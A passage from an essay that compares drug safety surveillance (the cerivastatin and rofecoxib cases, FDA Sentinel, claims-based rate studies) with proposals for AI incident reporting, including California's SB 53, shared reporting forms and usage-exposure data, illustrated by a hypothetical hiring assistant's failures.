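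Cerivastatin, one of the cholesterol drugs called statins, was also dangerous on its own. It accounted for about 2% of US statin prescriptions but 57% of reported rhabdomyolysis cases among statin users. There were 31 reported deaths from the condition, or 3.16 per million prescriptions, compared with 0.09 per million for the other statins. This gap is so wide that the usual objections to spontaneous reports matter little here.

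Bayer took more than 18 months after the first cases to tell doctors never to prescribe cerivastatin with gemfibrozil. Its scientists analysed the FDA's reports and found that cerivastatin substantially raised the risk even without gemfibrozil, but as far as Psaty and colleagues could establish, the company never published the analysis. It withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001. Psaty and colleagues blame a conflict of interest, since the company that profits from a drug also judges the evidence against it, and they recommend that an independent group judge it instead. Their account relies on documents from a lawsuit, which may not show everything Bayer did.

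Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, was much harder to catch because it caused heart attacks, which are common. Suppose 100,000 older people take a drug for a year, and 1,000 of them would have had a heart attack without it. If the drug raises the risk by half, it causes 500 more, but a doctor who sees one of the 1,500 patients has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Rhabdomyolysis affected only about 3 in 100,000 people a year in the placebo groups of large statin trials. A drug that made it ten times as common would cause only about 30 extra cases in the same 100,000 people, but each one would look unusual to a doctor.

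The first strong evidence against rofecoxib came from a trial in 2000 that compared it with another painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks, but one possible explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, according to *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*. A comparison between two drugs, or two AI models, can't show which one is unusual. The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial against a placebo also found extra heart attacks and strokes.

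Studies of medical records found similar evidence. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan, and linked high doses to roughly three times the risk. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) found an association between drugs of this type and heart attacks in the records of two Boston hospitals.

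AI products can fail in both ways. A rejection email written in gibberish is like rhabdomyolysis, because anyone who sees it knows something has gone wrong. A screening assistant that ranks older applicants slightly too low is more like rofecoxib, because employers reject most applicants anyway and no single rejection would look odd.

### Finding the denominator

Active surveillance means searching records for harm instead of waiting for reports. The FDA's version is the Sentinel System, which Congress set in motion with a 2007 law. Insurers and health systems keep their own patients' records. The FDA sends them all the same analysis program, each runs it on its own data, and they return totals. A typical analysis has four steps:

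1. Find everyone who started taking the drug, using prescription records.
2. Add up how long each person took it.
3. Count the relevant diagnoses during that time.
4. Do the same for similar patients on another drug, and compare the two rates.

The prescriptions provide the denominator, and the diagnoses provide the count of harms whether or not any doctor suspected the drug.

Before Sentinel existed, *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (Graham, Staffa and colleagues, 2004) used insurance claims from 11 health plans to measure this risk for cerivastatin. Among 252,460 patients, 24 were hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis during treatment. The rate for cerivastatin alone was 5.34 per 10,000 patient-years, about 12 times the rate for three other statins. For patients who took it with gemfibrozil or a related drug, the rate was 1,035 per 10,000,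 or about one patient in ten each year. Spontaneous reports had suggested that the combination was dangerous but could not have produced this rate.

The study also shows the limits of the method. Although it covered a quarter of a million patients, its estimate for cerivastatin alone was based on about four cases, so the confidence interval ran from 1.46 to 13.68 per 10,000. The study was also published three years after the drug had left the market.

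Researchers later tried to make such searches faster. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tested near-real-time monitoring on old data from nine health plans. It used sequential methods, which require stronger evidence because the data are checked repeatedly.

Operators that pooled their results could use a shared program in the same way, but someone would still have to determine which emails in the screening assistant's logs involved a failure. An insurer's records already contain diagnoses because a doctor examined the patient and sent a bill.

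### Proposals for AI

Most public information about AI incidents comes from volunteers. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two public databases, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which held 905 and 657 incidents respectively in May 2024. Anyone can submit a case to either, and editors review it before publication, but neither offers any incentive to report. The totals are small for a technology with so many users, and a misdirected rejection email would be unlikely to appear in either database unless a journalist wrote about it.

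*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI and cites the FDA's systems for drugs, vaccines and devices as examples. According to the report, a government would have to decide which events to report, what information to include, who must report and who may do so voluntarily, and who receives the results. The choice of who reports matters most for third-party products, because if only developers must report, the system will miss whatever operators don't tell them.

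*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a draft of a common reporting form. The form has fields for the model's name and version, its intended use (hiring is one of the options), how people were actually using it, how much autonomy the system had, and which outside tools or APIs it used. The reporter can also suggest whether the data, the model, the system or its deployment caused the incident. The firm could fill in nearly all of this for the medical-leave email, but the applicant who received the email could fill in almost none of it.

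Two papers from April 2026 discuss the need for data on exposure, meaning how much people use each system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns that without exposure estimates, a harmful system looks the same as a popular one. It also finds that existing reporting requirements leave the vast majority of AI deployments uncovered. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes tracking each type of harm through phases, much as health agencies track a disease. It suggests using these phases with the EU's and California's reporting laws, but acknowledges that the method needs better exposure data to reach its potential.

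### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

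The threshold is very high. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that critical incidents include cases where losing control of a model kills or injures someone, and cases where a catastrophic risk materialises. A California State Assembly analysis described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even 10,000 emails like the medical-leave one would not qualify.

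SB 53 does not require operators, the companies that build products on someone else's model, to report critical incidents unless they also developed a frontier model. The law also lets members of the public report them, so the screening firm could file a report voluntarily, as a doctor can through MedWatch.

The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This is reasonable, since a developer shouldn't be held responsible for an operator's broken database. But the exclusion may be hard to apply when the database supplied the wrong record and the model repeated it.

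The text of the statute on CounselStack requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to name the operator's product or state how many people used it. From January 2027, the state must publish anonymised annual reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These may help show what kinds of disaster have occurred, but nobody could use them to estimate a failure rate for ordinary products. The EU's incident rules will reach further, because they will apply to companies like the screening firm from December 2027.

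### How well the comparison holds

A drug stays the same for years, so reports on a 0.3 mg tablet from 1998 and 2000 concern the same product, and evidence builds up. But the screening firm might change its prompt every month. Twelve complaints in a year might then mean one for each version, too few to show whether any version was worse. Investigators could instead group complaints by a part that had stayed the same, such as the model or the search software, if each report identified it.

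The screening firm also had an advantage over drug makers in fixing problems, because it could correct its search code for every customer in a day. Bayer's warning against combining cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, by contrast, had little effect. Both drugs were involved in 63% of confirmed rhabdomyolysis cases in the months before the warning, 70% around the time of it and 62% afterwards. The firm could also rerun the request that caused a failure with the suspect passage removed, whereas a doctor would hesitate to give a patient the same drug again as a test.

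Doctors have the training to connect a symptom with a drug, and most still don't report reactions. Recruiters and applicants are less equipped to connect a problem with a language model. *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib* warns that consumers' reports can be incomplete and biased because consumers lack medical knowledge. But the German study found signs that patients describe reactions in more detail than professionals do. An applicant could likewise describe exactly what the email disclosed, even without knowing that a language model wrote it. The firm could then add the technical details, as device manufacturers do for hospitals.

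The comparison is weakest for errors that nobody notices. A patient with rhabdomyolysis is in pain and has an abnormal blood test, but an applicant whom the assistant wrongly ranks fortieth gets an ordinary rejection. Better reporting rules would do almost nothing to reveal these errors. Detecting them requires the equivalent of the rofecoxib studies, such as tests with matched CVs or analyses of pooled shortlisting rates.

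Usage counts should be easier to get for AI than for drugs. The FDA has to estimate how many people took a tablet, but the screening firm's software can count every email it sends. A developer that charges for its API knows how much text each customer processed, although it doesn't know this for models that people download. The counts exist in most cases, but no general rule requires companies to report them.

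### What could transfer

The device rules' most useful idea for AI is the duty on the organisation that uses the product. For the screening assistant, that organisation is the employer, which could be required to tell the firm within ten working days of learning that an applicant's data had gone to the wrong person. The reporting threshold would have to be lower than death or serious injury, or there would be nothing to report, and small businesses could have an exemption like the one for doctors' offices. The Swiss experience suggests that a duty alone would produce few reports. The firm's software could help by searching for emails whose applicant numbers don't match and drafting the report automatically, much as Weber and colleagues used diagnosis codes.

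A shared reporting form would make it possible to find dangerous combinations. Investigators noticed gemfibrozil's role because the reports on cerivastatin listed the patients' other medicines. Similarly, if five of the first six disclosures came from products that used the same search tool, investigators would see the pattern only if the form recorded each product's tools as well as its model.

Reports also need to reach the developer. A packer or distributor whose name is on a drug's label can meet its reporting duty by sending serious reports to the manufacturer within five days. The screening firm could do the same whenever the model might have contributed to a failure, and the developer would then have to investigate. Under Anthropic's current terms, sending such a report would risk admitting a breach, so an AI version of the rule would need to state, as the drug rule does, that a report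 is not an admission. A copy should go to a regulator, since the cerivastatin case shows what can happen when the manufacturer is the main judge of its own reports.

Finally, companies could report usage totals. The eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports* requires a drug company to tell the FDA each year how many units of each strength it distributed and, where possible, how many patients took the drug. The company doesn't have to disclose prices, which suggests that a regulator can collect such totals without demanding every commercial secret. For the medical-leave failure, the most useful total would be the number of emails sent, since the number of requests per email could vary between products.

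Suppose hiring products built on one model send 2 million emails in a year and lead to 30 reported disclosures. Products built on a second model send 200,000 and lead to 10. The first model has three times as many reports, but its reported rate is lower, at 15 per million emails compared with 50 for the second.

Even that ranking could be wrong. If people reported 6% of the disclosures from the first group and 20% from the second, the true rate would be 250 per million in both. To find out, someone would have to search a random sample of each group's logs for disclosures and check how many had led to a report.
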